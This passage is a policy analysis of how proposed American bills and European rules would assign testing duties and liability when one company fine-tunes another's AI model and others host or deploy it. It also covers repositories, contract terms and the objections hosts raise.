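In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, including ordinary negligence law, but it would limit the liability of the licensed organisations that verify very large developers' safety measures. If a verifier carelessly approved A's measures and a catastrophe followed, victims could not sue it for carelessness. They could sue it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. This limit would make verification easier to insure but would also weaken the verifier's incentive to ask what customers have done to A's model.

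### The same case under American and European rules

The table shows who would answer for B's version. In the open-weight case, A publishes its weights, B fine-tunes a downloaded copy, and C runs the result without any agreement with A. In the last case, A's weights are also open, but A is based in a country that does not cooperate with American regulators.

| Situation | Rules | Who would submit B's version for testing? | Who could face a penalty? |
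|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | American AI Security Act | A or B, depending on who counts as the developer | The company that had to submit it |
| Closed weights | FRONTIER Act | Nobody; A may have to publish a report | A; also C or D if it knowingly helps A defy an emergency order |
| Closed weights | European rules | Nobody; A tests it if it counts as part of A's own model | A for the model; D for any breach of the rules on AI systems |
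| Open weights | American AI Security Act | B if the duty covers modifiers; otherwise nobody | B or nobody |
| Open weights | FRONTIER Act | Nobody; B publishes a report only if it inherits A's compute | A for the original; B on that reading |
| Open weights | European rules | Nobody; B would have to test it only after a very large modification | A for the original; D for its application |
| A abroad | American AI Security Act | B if the duty covers modifiers; otherwise nobody | B in practice; A mostly on paper |
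| A abroad | FRONTIER Act | Nobody | A mostly on paper; B if it inherits A's compute |
| A abroad | European rules | Nobody; D must assess the model if A has clearly excluded the EU | A, or D in that situation |

According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act's duties fall on developers. If so, C and D would not have to check whether B's version had been reviewed. The Commerce Department's regulations could require that check if the final law allowed it.

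The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the opposite problem. The U.S. Senate bill's ban on deployment applies to any person, so C and D could break the law by offering B's version. To comply, they would depend on A and B for training details.

#### Repositories and models kept out of Europe

A repository stores model files for others to download. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if company A uploads its model to another company's repository, A is the provider and the repository is not. The repository therefore does not have to evaluate the model or document its training. If company B uploads a modified version of A's model to the same site, B becomes the provider of that version only if its modification was large enough, which it almost never is under the one-third rule.

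If A has clearly excluded the EU market but D still builds the model into a product sold there, D counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. D must then document a model it did not train and, if the model has systemic risk, evaluate it too. This is harsh for a small company, but it gives D good reason to choose a model whose developer accepts European duties.

The exclusion has to cover products that contain the model. In its Llama 3.2 licence, Meta withheld the image-reading models from companies based in the EU but allowed people there to use products that contained them. A partial exclusion like this would probably not make D the provider.

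#### When the original developer is out of reach

A penalty has little effect on a company with no assets in the country that imposes it. The FRONTIER Act calls for large developers to list their American offices but does not require them to have one. The AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, and the EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative. An agent makes it easier to start a case, but not necessarily to collect any money owed.

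Testers can download A's open weights without A's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they are less likely to obtain A's records. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would offer voluntary evaluation agreements only to companies outside "a foreign adversary". An American modifier such as B might qualify for an agreement while a Chinese A could not. CAISI would then learn about the fine-tuning from B but have to work out the rest by testing.

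Congress can also restrict what buyers may purchase. Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. If A were Chinese, D would lose its federal customers even if B's version had done well in every test. Private hospitals could still buy D's application, and the ban would give nobody a reason to test the application.

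### What contracts and usage policies already assign

Developers of closed models already control much of what their customers may do. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers to use their models for malicious hacking or weapons development, and a developer could close the account of a customer that modified its model and broke a similar rule. The developer could also require the model's host to report a theft of weights within 24 hours, which would fill the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves between hosts and developers. It could require customers that modify the model to pass a set of tests before the host serves their versions.

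These terms protect A better than they protect the public. Contracts for online services commonly cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If D pays A $200,000 a year and loses $20 million, it could recover only 1 per cent of its loss. The AI LEAD Act would restrict developers' use of contracts to waive deployers' rights or unreasonably limit the developers' own liability. Patients harmed by the application are not parties to any of these agreements, and a regulator cannot enforce a promise that B made only to A.

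Open-weight licences assign less responsibility. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that disclaims warranties and most liability. It does not require modifiers to test anything, but anyone who distributes modified files must state that they changed them. Meta's recent Llama licences also forbid certain uses and require the names of models derived from Llama to begin with "Llama". If people comply, the change notices and the naming rule could help officials trace where a version came from.

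### The objections of hosts and repositories

Repositories object that they cannot examine everything people upload. In 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other groups urged the EU not to treat the sharing of open components in public repositories as a commercial release. The Commission's decision to hold the uploader responsible largely fits that position. A repository could still run an automated check on models derived from a short list of highly capable originals, though it would miss any model whose uploader had hidden its origin.

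Cloud companies promise customers not to read their prompts, and they worry that banks and hospitals may leave if that promise changes. But a cloud company can check a model's fingerprint, verify a customer's identity or switch off a model without reading anyone's prompts. Privacy is a much stronger objection to continuous monitoring for misuse. Governments could limit that monitoring to models that have shown dangerous capabilities.

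Hosts might also remove too much if they could be fined for keeping a dangerous model online. A safety law could partly address this by borrowing a procedure from American copyright law. Since 1998, copyright law has generally protected online hosts from damages for users' infringements if they promptly remove material after a valid notice, and it lets the uploader object. Unlike copyright law, the safety law could accept notices only from CAISI or a court, so that a developer could not use them against a rival's fine-tune.

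The hardest objection to answer is that users will go elsewhere. Industry groups warned that the proposed identity checks would push foreign customers towards cloud providers in other countries, and anyone with suitable machines can run an open-weight model themselves. How much this matters depends on the size of the model. At 4 bits per weight, a model with one trillion weights fills 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few individuals own. A model with 30 billion weights fills 15 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer. Duties on hosts would therefore reach most users of the largest open models, but only some users of the small ones.
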